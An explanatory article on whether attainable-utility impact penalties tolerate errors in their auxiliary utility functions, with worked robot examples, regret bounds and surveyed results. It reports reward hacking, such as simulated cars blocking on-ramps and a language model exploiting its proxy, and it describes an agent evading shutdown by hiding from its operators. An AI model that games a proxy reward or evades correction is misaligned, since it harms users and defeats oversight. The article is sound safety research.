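# How robust are impact penalties to errors in the utility functions that define them?

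## What does it mean to use an approximate utility function indirectly?

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI system's reward to discourage large changes to the world. A utility function scores outcomes as better or worse, and nobody can write down one that captures everything people want. Any function that a designer specifies, or that a system learns from human behaviour, is therefore an approximation, and a capable system that maximises it may do great harm where it differs from what people want. Researchers proposed impact penalties because of this problem, but some of these penalties contain utility functions themselves. They penalise the system for changing its ability to score well on those functions. Those functions are approximations too, and it is an open question whether their errors matter as much.

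The question came up in the comments on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, an October 2019 forum post by TurnTrout (the pen name of Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University). TurnTrout (2019) argued that people judge how big a deal an event is by its effect on their attainable utility, which is how much of what they want they can still get, rather than by how much of the physical world it rearranges. For example, jumbling stars that no one will ever reach is an enormous physical change but matters to nobody.

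A commenter, riceissa, doubted that this idea would help anyone build a safe system. If impact means a change in what people can attain, a machine needs a detailed understanding of human values, and of the concepts in which people hold them, to tell a large impact from a small one. Measures that compare physical states seem easier to compute. Without that understanding of values, the machine would either do nothing or make a lot of mistakes. The approach therefore seemed to depend on progress in value learning, which means inferring what people want from their behaviour, statements or surroundings, and riceissa could not see what the theory of impact would add to safety after that progress.

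Matthew Barnett replied that maximising a "slightly off" utility function might be catastrophic, so value learning has little margin for error. Using slightly incorrect utility functions inside an impact measure would plausibly not cause a similar disaster, so an impact measure might work without a full solution to value learning.

The disagreement is about how accurate the utility function must be for each use. riceissa's objection holds only if a penalty needs value learning about as good as a maximiser needs. If Barnett is right, value learning can be too poor for safe maximisation but still good enough for a penalty to restrain an agent. He offered this as an intuition, without a derivation, and supported it with a sentence from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). *Conservative Agency* reports that its penalty tends to preserve the ability to optimise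 the correct reward function even when that function is missing from the set the penalty monitors. This is encouraging for Barnett, but it is a different claim from his. The experiments behind it used randomly generated functions in small grid worlds, and they do not show how fast the damage grows as a nearly correct function gets worse.

TurnTrout agreed with Barnett's comment but added that the approach he thought most promising would need no value learning. He also distinguished the theory of attainable utility, which describes why people find events impactful, from the question of what a designer should implement, which the theory leaves open. The objection had conflated the two.

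### Side effects

A designer might implement a guard against side effects, meaning harm that a system does while pursuing its goal because nobody thought to forbid it. The running example in *Conservative Agency* is a robotic factory assistant. Its designers reward it for doing some job, but the reward function contains no term for spilling paint, breaking expensive equipment or injuring workers.

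Adding those terms one by one will always leave some out. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans) divides a reward function into a part for the task and a part for how the system should treat its environment whatever the task. Designers build the system for the task, so they can anticipate most of what belongs in the first part. The second part has to cover everything else that could happen, so mistakes are more likely there. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for this second part. People have already mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a system that leaves them roughly as they are will satisfy many preferences that nobody listed.

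Designers who see the robot misbehave can correct its reward function repeatedly. This works well if the robot went to the wrong place, but badly if it wrecked a machine, because the correction comes after the damage. Turner and colleagues therefore intend the penalty only to keep the correct objective achievable until someone manages to specify it.

The worry has carried over from grid worlds to current systems. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) places language-model agents in the same line of research and notes that work on such agents has mostly looked for unrequested changes during evaluation rather than training.

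### Values and action values

The formal work describes the robot's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action (0.95 that the robot moves forward, say, and 0.05 that a wheel slips), and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. Four more terms do most of the work:

- **Discount factor (γ).** A number from 0 up to but not including 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a point one step away counts as 0.9 and a point two steps away as 0.81.
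- **Policy.** A rule that picks an action in every state, if need be with probabilities: at the fork, go left 100% of the time.
- **Value, V\*(s).** The highest expected discounted total that any policy can reach from state s. If the best policy earns 1 point at every step for ever and γ = 0.9, then V\* = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.
- **Action value, Q\*(s, a).** The same total when the agent first takes action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. An action that earns 1 point now and leads to a state worth 9 has Q\* = 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1.

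V\* denotes the attainable utility discussed in the 2019 exchange. It is always defined for a particular reward function, so the same state can be worth 10 under one function and 0 under another. It also measures potential. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the forum post in which he set out his penalty, Turner compares utility to the dollars a person has, and attainable utility to the further dollars that person could get within a year by acting optimally. A robot can therefore have a high attainable utility for cleaning even if it never cleans anything.

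### The penalty

Turner's penalty is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designers supply a primary reward R for the task and a finite auxiliary set of other reward functions, R₁, R₂ and so on. They also need an action ∅, the "no-op", by which the agent does nothing. The agent learns action values for every auxiliary function, although it never sets out to maximise any of them. Turner and colleagues then define three quantities, with Qᵢ for the action value under the auxiliary function Rᵢ:

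Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The agent maximises R_AUP. The penalty sums, over the auxiliary set, how much an action changes each attainable utility compared with doing nothing. The penalty is divided by the scale because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. Without this division, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would make the penalty ten times as large. This version of the scale requires positive auxiliary rewards. Designers can instead divide by the penalty of a mild reference action, such as making a single paperclip, which the original forum post suggested.

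The penalty strength λ sets how heavily impact counts against task performance. Loosely, the more the designers suspect that R is wrong, the higher they should set λ. *Towards a New Impact Measure* compares the penalty to regularisation in statistics, which keeps a model from fitting its training data so closely that it fails on other data. An agent can likewise fit the world so closely to one imperfect utility function that the world becomes useless for every other.

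The bars in the formula are absolute values, so AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. The penalty on gains discourages the robot from evading correction, though it also applies when the robot becomes better able to do the right thing. Suppose the robot predicts that its operators are about to switch it off. Hiding from them would raise its attainable utility for nearly every goal compared with sitting still. If AUP penalized only losses, the robot could hide without penalty.

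Suppose a robot stands at its charging dock with a part for the workbench. The bench is one step straight ahead, but a paint can stands in the way. If the robot goes straight, it will tip the can over and permanently stain the floor. Going around takes two steps and disturbs nothing. The robot earns 1 point for delivery, once, on the step that reaches the bench. The auxiliary set has two members, one that gives a point for every step that begins with a clean floor and one that gives a point for every step that begins with the robot at its dock. The discount factor is 0.9.

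| Action value at the dock | Do nothing | Straight through the paint | First step of the way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Robot at dock | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 9.9 | 0.9 |

In the middle column, the floor is clean when the robot sets off, which gives 1 point, and never again, so the clean-floor value falls from 10 to 1. For the dock, the robot collects 1 point now, misses the next one and could then return for good, so the value falls from 10 to 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. The penalty is the sum of the two drops, 9 + 0.9 = 9.9, and the scale is 10 + 10 = 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the scaled penalty is 0.67 × 9.9 / 20, or about 0.33, and the delivery is worth 0.67 instead of 1.

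On the way round, the first step incurs a penalty of 0.67 × 0.9 / 20, or about 0.03. The second step adds no penalty, because the dock is one step away from the bench, just as it was from the halfway point. The delivery comes a step later and counts as 0.9, so the total is 0.87. The short way totals only 0.67 with the penalty, so the robot goes round. Without the penalty, the short way would be worth 1 and the way round 0.9, so the robot would drive through the paint. It would also do so if the penalty's strength, λ, were below about 0.22.

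Later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) averaged the gaps over the auxiliary set and dropped the scale. In the example, the penalty for the spill would then be λ × 4.95, so a sensible λ is much smaller. In the paper's main comparison, λ never exceeded 0.1.

Turner and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, Q-learning, a common way for an agent to estimate action values from experience, converges on the 2019 version of the penalty. The proof holds for any finite auxiliary set, good or bad, so it shows that an agent can learn the penalty but not whether the penalty protects anything people care about.

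### Doing nothing as the baseline

The penalty measures impact by comparing each action with a baseline. If the baseline were the starting state, the robot would be penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The inaction baseline avoids this by using the state the world would be in now if the robot had never acted. However, it can also give the robot a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. For example, if a robot earns a point for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks, the intact vase keeps counting as impact, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted. The robot may therefore collect its point and then put the vase back on the belt.

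AUP instead uses a stepwise inaction baseline. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing from its current state, so it is penalized for rescuing the vase only at the moment of rescue.

A comparison one step ahead can miss effects that take several steps. If the robot has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, it can do nothing in the first and still disable the switch in the second, so the values of disabling it immediately and doing nothing barely differ. The planning version of AUP handles this by looking further ahead. It compares the result of acting once and then waiting with the result of waiting throughout.

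All of this assumes that doing nothing is safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system driving a car on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. For tasks like this, someone has to design a safe default policy first, which Lindner and colleagues consider an unsolved problem.

### Where the error can sit

A utility function can be wrong in three places in this set-up, and the paint example shows how the effects of these errors differ. Suppose the true utility function gives 1 point for the delivery and 1 point for each step that begins with a clean floor.

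In **direct use**, the designers give the robot an approximate utility function and the robot maximises it. If the approximation omits the floor, the robot drives through the paint because that route scores 0.1 points higher under the approximate function. Under the true utility function, that route is worth only 2, while the one it gave up is worth 10.9.

The same faulty function can also serve as the **primary reward under a penalty**. The robot then goes round, as the arithmetic above showed. AUP exists to contain errors in this reward, which the 2019 paper treats as inevitable.

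**Indirect use** puts an approximate utility function in the auxiliary set, where it affects behaviour only through the penalty. If the clean-floor function is slightly wrong, giving 0.9 points per step instead of the correct 1, the penalty for the spill drops from 9.9 to 9.0 and the scale from 20 to 19. The resulting deduction falls from 0.33 to 0.32, and the robot still goes round. If the error is gross and the clean-floor function is left out altogether, only the dock remains in the set. The straight route then scores 0.94, against 0.84 for going round, and the robot spills the paint.

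Errors in the auxiliary set are the main question, because Barnett's conjecture is about them and their effect is not obvious from the formula. They may do less harm than errors in a utility function that an agent maximises. A maximiser seeks the states that its utility function scores highest, so it is drawn to states that the function overrates. An AUP agent runs no such search on its auxiliary functions. It gains nothing by scoring well on a wrong one, and a modest error only changes the penalty for some actions.

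But the agent does search for plans that earn the primary reward with a low penalty. If an error in the auxiliary utility functions gives a harmful plan a low penalty, the agent can find that plan, and a more capable agent will find it more often. *Towards a New Impact Measure* begins by requiring that no clever strategy let an advanced agent evade the measure, which covers this case. Whether a slightly wrong auxiliary set allows such strategies depends on how much an error of a given size can distort the penalty, and on how that distortion compares with the loss the same error causes when an agent maximises the utility function directly.

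## How much can a small error cost an agent that maximises the utility function directly?

Barnett's case for impact penalties assumed that an ordinary maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function might cause a catastrophe. Whether this is true depends on how one measures the error. If the approximate function is nearly right in every state and for every action, a maximiser loses very little, and there is a short proof of this. But designers can usually measure only the average error, and an agent can do great harm by maximising a function whose average error is tiny.

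### Errors that are small everywhere

Let ε be the worst-case error, the largest gap between the true and approximate rewards across all states and actions. Regret is the true reward an agent loses by maximising the approximate function instead of the true one. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring the distance between reward functions, proves two lemmas that together limit the regret.

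The first lemma is about a single policy. At each step, the rewards that the two functions assign to the policy differ by at most ε, so their discounted totals differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ).

The second lemma compares two policies: the one that is truly best and the one that the agent chooses. The chosen policy scores at least as high as the best one under the approximate function, or the agent would not have chosen it. The approximate function can underrate the best policy by at most ε/(1 − γ), and it can overrate the chosen one by at most the same amount. The chosen policy therefore falls short by no more than the sum of the two:

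Regret ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the regret is at most 0.2. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the highest possible total is 10, so the agent loses at most 2% of it. Raising γ to 0.99 raises the bound to 2 and the highest possible total to 100, so the share stays at 2%. An agent that chooses once between two places to stay forever can lose almost as much as the bound allows, so no smaller bound holds in general.

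The formula has no term for the agent's ability, so even a far more capable planner that searched every possible plan would lose no more than 2%. The premise is therefore false for errors of this kind.

The error has to be small compared with the gap between the best and worst policies. Suppose the true rewards run only from −0.005 to 0.005 and the approximate function reverses their signs. The worst-case error is still 0.01, but the agent now picks the worst policy. The bound of 0.2 holds but is useless, because the best and worst policies are only 0.1 apart. Skalse and colleagues handle this by standardising both functions before comparing them. Their distance limits the regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, the approximate function ranks some policy above a much better one. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random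 environments, one version of the distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for an earlier measure. But calculating the distance requires the true reward function, which designers don't have.

The bound also does not protect against omissions. The paint robot's designers left out the clean floor, which created an error of 1 at every step that began with the floor clean. With ε = 1, the bound permits a regret of 20. The best route was worth only 10.9, and the robot lost 8.9.

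### Errors that are small on average

Designers often learn a reward function from data, such as people's comparisons between pieces of behaviour, and then test it on more data of the same kind. The test measures the average error over the situations in the data. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent that maximises the function will move into different situations, where the test result may no longer hold.

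For example, suppose a workshop robot can earn 0.9 points at every step by doing its job. The learned reward function is exact everywhere except in front of the camera that counts finished parts. If the robot stands there and holds up a part, the function gives it 1 point, but the true reward is 0. One record in a thousand comes from that spot, so the average error is 0.001. The robot goes to the camera and stays there, so its true total is 0, while doing the job would have been worth 9. If 0.001 were the worst-case error, the regret could not exceed 0.02.

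An average can still guarantee something if the data cover every situation. This follows from a short calculation, not a published theorem. Suppose every combination of state and action makes up at least a share p of the data. An error of size ε anywhere then adds at least pε to the average error δ, so ε can't be larger than δ/p. Putting this into the bound gives

Regret ≤ 2δ / (p(1 − γ))

In the workshop, p is at most 0.001. To lower the limit on regret to 0.2, the designers would need an average error of 0.00001 or less, a hundredth of what they measured. In a world with a million combinations and data spread evenly over them, they would need an average error of 0.00000001 or less. If the data leave out any combination entirely, p is 0 and a small average error puts no limit on regret. Data from people or careful robots are likely to include the fewest examples of strange or dangerous behaviour,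 which a maximiser may have reason to choose.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found this pattern in five simulated environments. They call the approximate reward function a proxy, and consider it reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that an ordinary "base policy" visits. They say an agent trained on the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy.

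One environment is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the autonomous cars imitate human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But the cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely while the cars on the ramps stood still.

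| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic mitigation | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model trained on human preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 | not trained |
| Tomato-watering grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The figures are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better. In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy led to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train the language model on its "true" reward, which was itself a larger learned model, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

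They picked environments in which they expected reward hacking, so the table doesn't show how often a reasonable proxy fails. It does show that a good correlation on ordinary behaviour is not enough to prevent it. They considered defining a good proxy by its worst-case error, but rejected the idea because in many realistic cases the error can be arbitrarily large in some states. Their remedy is to keep the agent close to the base policy, which means it no longer simply maximises the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes this approach as its starting point.

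### How the loss grows with optimisation

An agent that maximises a flawed utility function often helps at first. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that as an agent gets better at maximising a proxy for the true reward, the true reward commonly rises and then falls. If designers can put a bound on how much the two reward functions differ in direction, they can calculate when to stop training, before any reward function within that bound starts to fall. Stopping then gives up further gains if the true reward would have kept rising.

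A similar effect appears without training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and a learned reward model picks the one it scores highest. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the regret is provably at least proportional to the reward model's error times the square root of N. With the same reward model, generating a hundred times as many answers raises this minimum regret tenfold, because a larger search is more likely to find an answer that the reward model overrates.

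How badly the search ends depends on the largest errors, even if they are very rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how quickly larger errors become less likely. A plan's score is its true value plus an error. If large errors are very rare compared with large true values, a plan with an extreme score probably has a high true value. If the errors have a heavy tail, so that extreme ones are not so rare, an extreme score probably comes from a huge error, and the plan's true value may be ordinary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal and strong when it does harm.

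*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case in which optimising the score drives the true value towards zero, because plans with large errors also tend to have low true values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies language models trained on human feedback and finds bad outcomes when errors are heavy-tailed, but also milder cases in which the true utility grows without limit despite some error. These results are consistent with the 2ε/(1 − γ) bound, because a small worst-case error rules out extreme errors.

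### Leaving something out

The errors so far have been wrong numbers. Designers can also leave out something people care about, even if they get every number right for the things they list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

In their model, a state of the world consists of attributes, and people prefer more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so at some point an agent can raise one only by lowering another. The designers give the agent a proxy utility function that covers only some of the attributes. The agent then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

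Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and their true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The first two attributes are easier to measure, so the designers put only those in the proxy.

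To put numbers on this, suppose revenue and engagement start at 2, diversity and well-being start at 6, and no attribute can fall below 0:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Agent maximises revenue + engagement | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The same, with the other two held fixed | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
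| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The agent first uses up spare resources, which does no harm. Then it starts to trade away diversity and well-being. These trades are worth making for a while, and if the agent lowers the two together, it passes through the best possible state, with all four attributes at 5. But the proxy gives it no reason to stop there. After that point each trade does more harm than good, and the system ends up worse than when it started.

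Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two theorems about this process. The first is that if the agent settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could lower one further and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so it would not have settled. They note that this need not be a disaster. In the example, the minimum is 0 and the final utility is 14.1.

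The second theorem gives the conditions under which an error can be disastrous, meaning that for any level of utility, the agent will end at or below that level if the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every choice of proxy attributes exactly when, for each level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can be enough to ensure this. If each attribute adds less utility per unit of resources the more of it there is, extreme trades eventually become bad.

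The theorem needs strong assumptions. The proxy must always reward more of its attributes, which excludes a robot that is rewarded for delivering one part and gains nothing from delivering more. The agent must also optimise the proxy fully, and it must be able to push some omitted attribute low enough to be intolerable. When these assumptions hold, the worst-case error is also enormous, so the regret bound gives no protection.

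#### An agent that leaves the rest alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then change the agent so that it keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value. They define the proxy as the true utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at those values. The proxy therefore equals the true utility in every state the agent can reach, and any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the recommender example, the agent reaches 19.5 instead of 14.1, without any information about how much diversity or well-being is worth.

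This result is the best theoretical support so far for using an impact penalty when the objective is incomplete, but it assumes an ideal penalty. The agent must keep the omitted attributes exactly unchanged even though nobody has listed them, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult. The proxy must also be correct about the attributes it includes. Their agent preserves the attributes themselves, whereas AUP penalises changes in the ability to achieve various goals. The result therefore supports the aim of an impact penalty, but doesn't show whether a penalty built from slightly wrong utility functions would achieve it.

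The ideal agent also stops short of the best possible state, because it can never trade diversity for revenue, even when that would help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a human can get closer to that state by changing the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the agent trades between the attribute that currently matters most per unit of resources and the one that matters least, and leaves the others unchanged. If returns diminish smoothly, this process converges on the best state. AUP is meant to keep such corrections possible.

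### The fragility of value

The belief that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe is older than these theorems. Its best-known source is *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail.

Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might value the feeling of discovery or friendship but not the real thing, and so spend eternity feeling that it had made discoveries when it had made none. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious there to enjoy them, though he was unsure whether this is possible. He concluded, "A single blow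 and all value shatters," but added that only some blows would do this.

The essay is an informal argument from examples, each of which removes a whole dimension of value. None of these errors is small in the sense of the regret bound. The mind without boredom differs from us by only one value, but it gives endless repetition close to the highest possible score, while the true utility function gives it close to nothing. The error is almost as large as the whole scale. One can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky says about boredom and still believe that a function with a small worst-case error is safe to maximise.

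A forum post, *On the fragility of values*, makes a similar distinction. It describes an agent that maximises the sum of the correct utility function U and some other function W. If W can vary by no more than one unit, and one unit is small on U's scale, the resulting world will still be good. The post concludes that values are reasonably robust once someone has fully spelled them out as a utility function, and that defining them is the fragile step.

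A commenter on the post objected that a thing can be plentiful even if nobody is maximising it. The modern world does not aim to produce carbon dioxide, but it produces a great deal. And if people value something only as a means to other things, leaving it out of the utility function makes no difference. The commenter is right that not every omission is fatal. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, each omitted attribute uses up resources that the agent wants for something else, so their theorem would not cover an attribute that maximising the proxy produces without extra resources. But the objection barely weakens the boredom example. Yudkowsky had already argued that an efficient agent would explore only as much as it needed to, then keep exploiting the best option it had found. It would eventually stop trying new things, which people would not want.

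Modern systems learn values from large amounts of human data, and a function learned this way seems less likely to omit boredom altogether than a list written by hand. That makes the simplest version of Yudkowsky's examples less likely. But the data contain few records of a world optimised to an extreme, so a learned function may be badly wrong about such a world even if it is accurate about ordinary life.

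### Which errors are dangerous to maximise?

Some errors are harmless however large they are. If a designer doubles every reward, the worst-case error may be huge, but the agent behaves exactly as before. The same is true of potential shaping, where the designer adds a bonus for moving towards a goal and takes it back when the agent moves away. Skalse and colleagues use an earlier theorem that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward.

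A wrong weight can also do surprisingly little harm. In the recommender example, suppose the designers include all four attributes but give well-being half the weight it deserves. The agent then lets well-being fall to 2.8 and raises the others to about 5.5, and the true utility is 19.4 out of a possible 20. If they leave well-being out entirely, it falls to 0 and the true utility is 17.3. This loss is modest only because, in the example, losing all well-being subtracts just 5 points and gains in the other attributes make up part of that loss. If people regard a community with no well-being as intolerable, leaving well-being out is catastrophic, whereas halving its weight still preserves some of it.

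Large errors are therefore dangerous when they affect situations that a maximiser can reach and would choose. Omitting a value is dangerous if that value competes with the stated goal for resources and people could not accept its lowest level. A learned function is dangerous if it greatly overrates a situation that was rare in its data. A function with either flaw could still have a tiny average error on an ordinary test. To rule these flaws out, the designers would have to know how wrong the function is in situations that nobody has yet seen, so they will often not know whether their "slightly wrong" function is safe. Barnett's premise is reasonable for a function whose safety is unknown.

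## How much does the same error change an impact penalty?

If designers put a slightly wrong utility function in the auxiliary set, its errors change how large the agent's effects appear to be. For a single action, the distortion is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is also the bound on a direct maximiser's regret. Over a long plan, however, the agent can destroy everything of value while the penalty stays at zero, even if ε is small. Worst-case bounds therefore give no reason to prefer using the function in a penalty to maximising it directly. A better reason is that the agent gains nothing by seeking out the errors in its auxiliary functions.

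### The limit for one action

Suppose R is the true reward function and R̂ is an approximation with worst-case error ε. For any policy, the discounted totals under R and R̂ differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Attainable utility is the total that the best policy earns. The best policy under R earns at most ε/(1 − γ) less under R̂, so the attainable utility under R̂ is at most that far below the true one. Swapping the two functions shows that it is also at most that far above.

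AUP subtracts one action value from another, so two of these errors can combine. In the worst case, R̂ overrates the result of acting and underrates the result of doing nothing. Writing Q̂ for action values under R̂, this gives

|Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| ≤ |Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, ∅)| + 2ε / (1 − γ)

The left side is the action's true effect on attainable utility, and the right side is the measured effect plus some slack. This short derivation is not a published theorem, but Turner et al.'s *Conservative Agency* uses the same last step to prove that an agent can learn the penalty. The errors in that proof come from the agent's unfinished estimates of action values, so they shrink with experience, whereas an error in the reward function stays however long the agent trains.

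With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and rewards from 0 to 1, the slack is 0.2, or 2% of the highest possible total of 10. An action with no measured effect can therefore lower true attainable utility by at most 0.2, and an action that lowers it by 9 will have a measured effect of at least 8.8. The inequality also holds with the true and measured effects swapped, so a harmless action can have a measured effect of up to 0.2, and the agent may avoid it unnecessarily.

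The effect measured here is for one function, but a penalty usually combines many. If the penalty averages over thirty functions, an action might affect only the one that approximates the true utility function. A measured effect of 3 on that function would then give an average of only 0.1, and the slack still has to be added to the 3.

### Over a whole plan

If the world stays exactly as it is whenever the agent does nothing, the slack does not grow with the number of actions, even if a plan contains thousands. Each measured effect is then the change in measured attainable utility from one state to the next, apart from a factor of γ (assuming that rewards depend only on the state). These changes add up to at least the total change between the first state and the last. The approximate function's errors about the states in between do not affect that total, so the slack of 2ε/(1 − γ) applies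 only once.

If the world changes while the agent is idle, the slack can apply again at every step. Suppose a workshop robot has 50 tins of paint. At each step it can use up a tin, do nothing, or hand the workshop back to its owners for good. After the handover, the owners get 0.02 points per step for each tin that is left, so a full store gives them 1 point per step. Nothing else earns true reward.

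The approximate function is never wrong by more than 0.01. It overrates every step after the handover by 0.01 if the robot was working just before the handover, and underrates each one by the same amount if the robot was idle.

Suppose the robot has just been working and still has all 50 tins. If it uses one, the approximate function gives a handover a value of 49 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.99 points per step. If it does nothing, the value is 50 × 0.02 − 0.01, which is also 0.99. The measured effect of using the tin is therefore zero, and the same is true of every later tin. If the robot's task rewards painting, it will empty the store without incurring a penalty, and the true attainable utility will fall from 9 to 0.

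An agent that maximised this function directly would hand over the workshop at once, with all 50 tins in it, and lose nothing. Indirect use is far worse than direct use here, even though the function and its error of 0.01 are the same, because AUP does not penalise losses that would have happened anyway. Under the approximate function, the robot's attainable utility falls at each step whether or not it uses the paint.

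#### Penalties on the final impact

A penalty on the total change since the start would catch the paint robot, because the measured attainable utility falls from 9.09 to 0.09. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) studies similar "distance-impact penalties", which use a measure of the distance between states, and proves that their size depends only on the agent's final impact on its environment. Errors about the states the agent passes through on the way therefore can't accumulate.

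Griffin and colleagues also analyse what happens if designers choose the wrong penalty. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions for the error to leave the optimal policy unchanged, and give error bounds for optimal policies. In their grid worlds, the penalties prevented side effects and still let the agent complete its task.

Their theorems are about distances between states, so they don't apply directly to AUP, but attainable utilities can be used to define such a distance. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines an "attainable utility distance" that averages the differences in attainable utility over a distribution of reward functions, and proves it is a distance in the mathematical sense. If each reward function is wrong by at most ε, this average is wrong by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), by the same argument as before. A penalty on the final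 distance would include that error once.

However, measuring the distance from the starting state once again penalises the robot for changes it didn't cause. And if only the final impact counts, the robot can do damage along the way without penalty, as long as it repairs the damage before the end.

The total loss can also be limited without auxiliary utility functions. Turner and colleagues (2020) prove that if an agent preserves its ability to return to the initial state, the true attainable utility can fall only by a bounded amount. They add that irreversible changes often make returning impossible. The paint robot, for example, can't put used paint back in the tin.

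### From the penalty to the policy

One can also ask how much worse the agent's whole policy becomes when its auxiliary functions are wrong. Take the version of AUP that averages over the auxiliary set without dividing by a scale, and suppose every auxiliary function has a worst-case error of at most ε. The penalty is then wrong by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and the penalised reward by λ times as much. Since the agent maximises the penalised reward, the regret bound for direct use applies to it, with this larger error in place of ε:

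Regret ≤ 4λε / (1 − γ)²

This limit also comes from a short derivation. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, it is 0.4 when γ = 0.9, compared with 0.2 for direct use, and 40 when γ = 0.99, compared with 2. The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because errors add up over the whole future twice, first in each attainable utility and then in the agent's sum of penalties.

The limit for indirect use is the lower of the two only if λ is below (1 − γ)/2. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a penalty that weak deducts at most half a point for any action.

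The two kinds of regret also measure different things. For direct use, regret is lost true utility. For indirect use, it is the loss on a different objective, the primary reward minus a correctly calculated penalty. An agent with no regret on that objective may still achieve little true utility if its primary reward is wrong. The looser bound for indirect use therefore doesn't prove that it is more dangerous, but these bounds don't support calling it safer either.

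Dividing by the scale, as the 2019 version of AUP does, makes the effect of an error depend on where the agent is. A step in Turner and colleagues' convergence proof shows that if the penalty P and the scale S are each wrong by at most e, their ratio is wrong by at most e(P + S) / (S(S − e)). The scaled penalty should be 1 whether P and S are both 10 or both 0.5, but when e is 0.2, the limit on its error is 0.04 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. A small error can therefore erase the whole penalty where the agent could attain little anyway.

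### Errors that cancel

Some errors have no effect on the penalty. Turner and colleagues prove this for the case in which designers multiply every auxiliary reward by the same positive number c and add a constant b. Each action value then becomes cQ + b/(1 − γ). AUP subtracts one action value from another, which cancels the constant term and leaves a penalty c times as large. Dividing by the scale cancels c too, but only if the scale is itself a penalty, such as that of a mild reference action.

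The default scale in *Conservative Agency* is the sum of the action values for doing nothing, so the constant doesn't cancel. In the paint-can example from the start, suppose the clean-floor function gives 10 points for a clean floor and 9 for a stained one, instead of 1 and 0. An agent that maximised this function would behave as before. With this function in the auxiliary set, the penalty for the spill is still 9.9, but the scale rises from 20 to 110. The deduction therefore falls from 0.33 to 0.06, and the robot spills the paint because driving through it scores 0.94, while going round scores 0.89.

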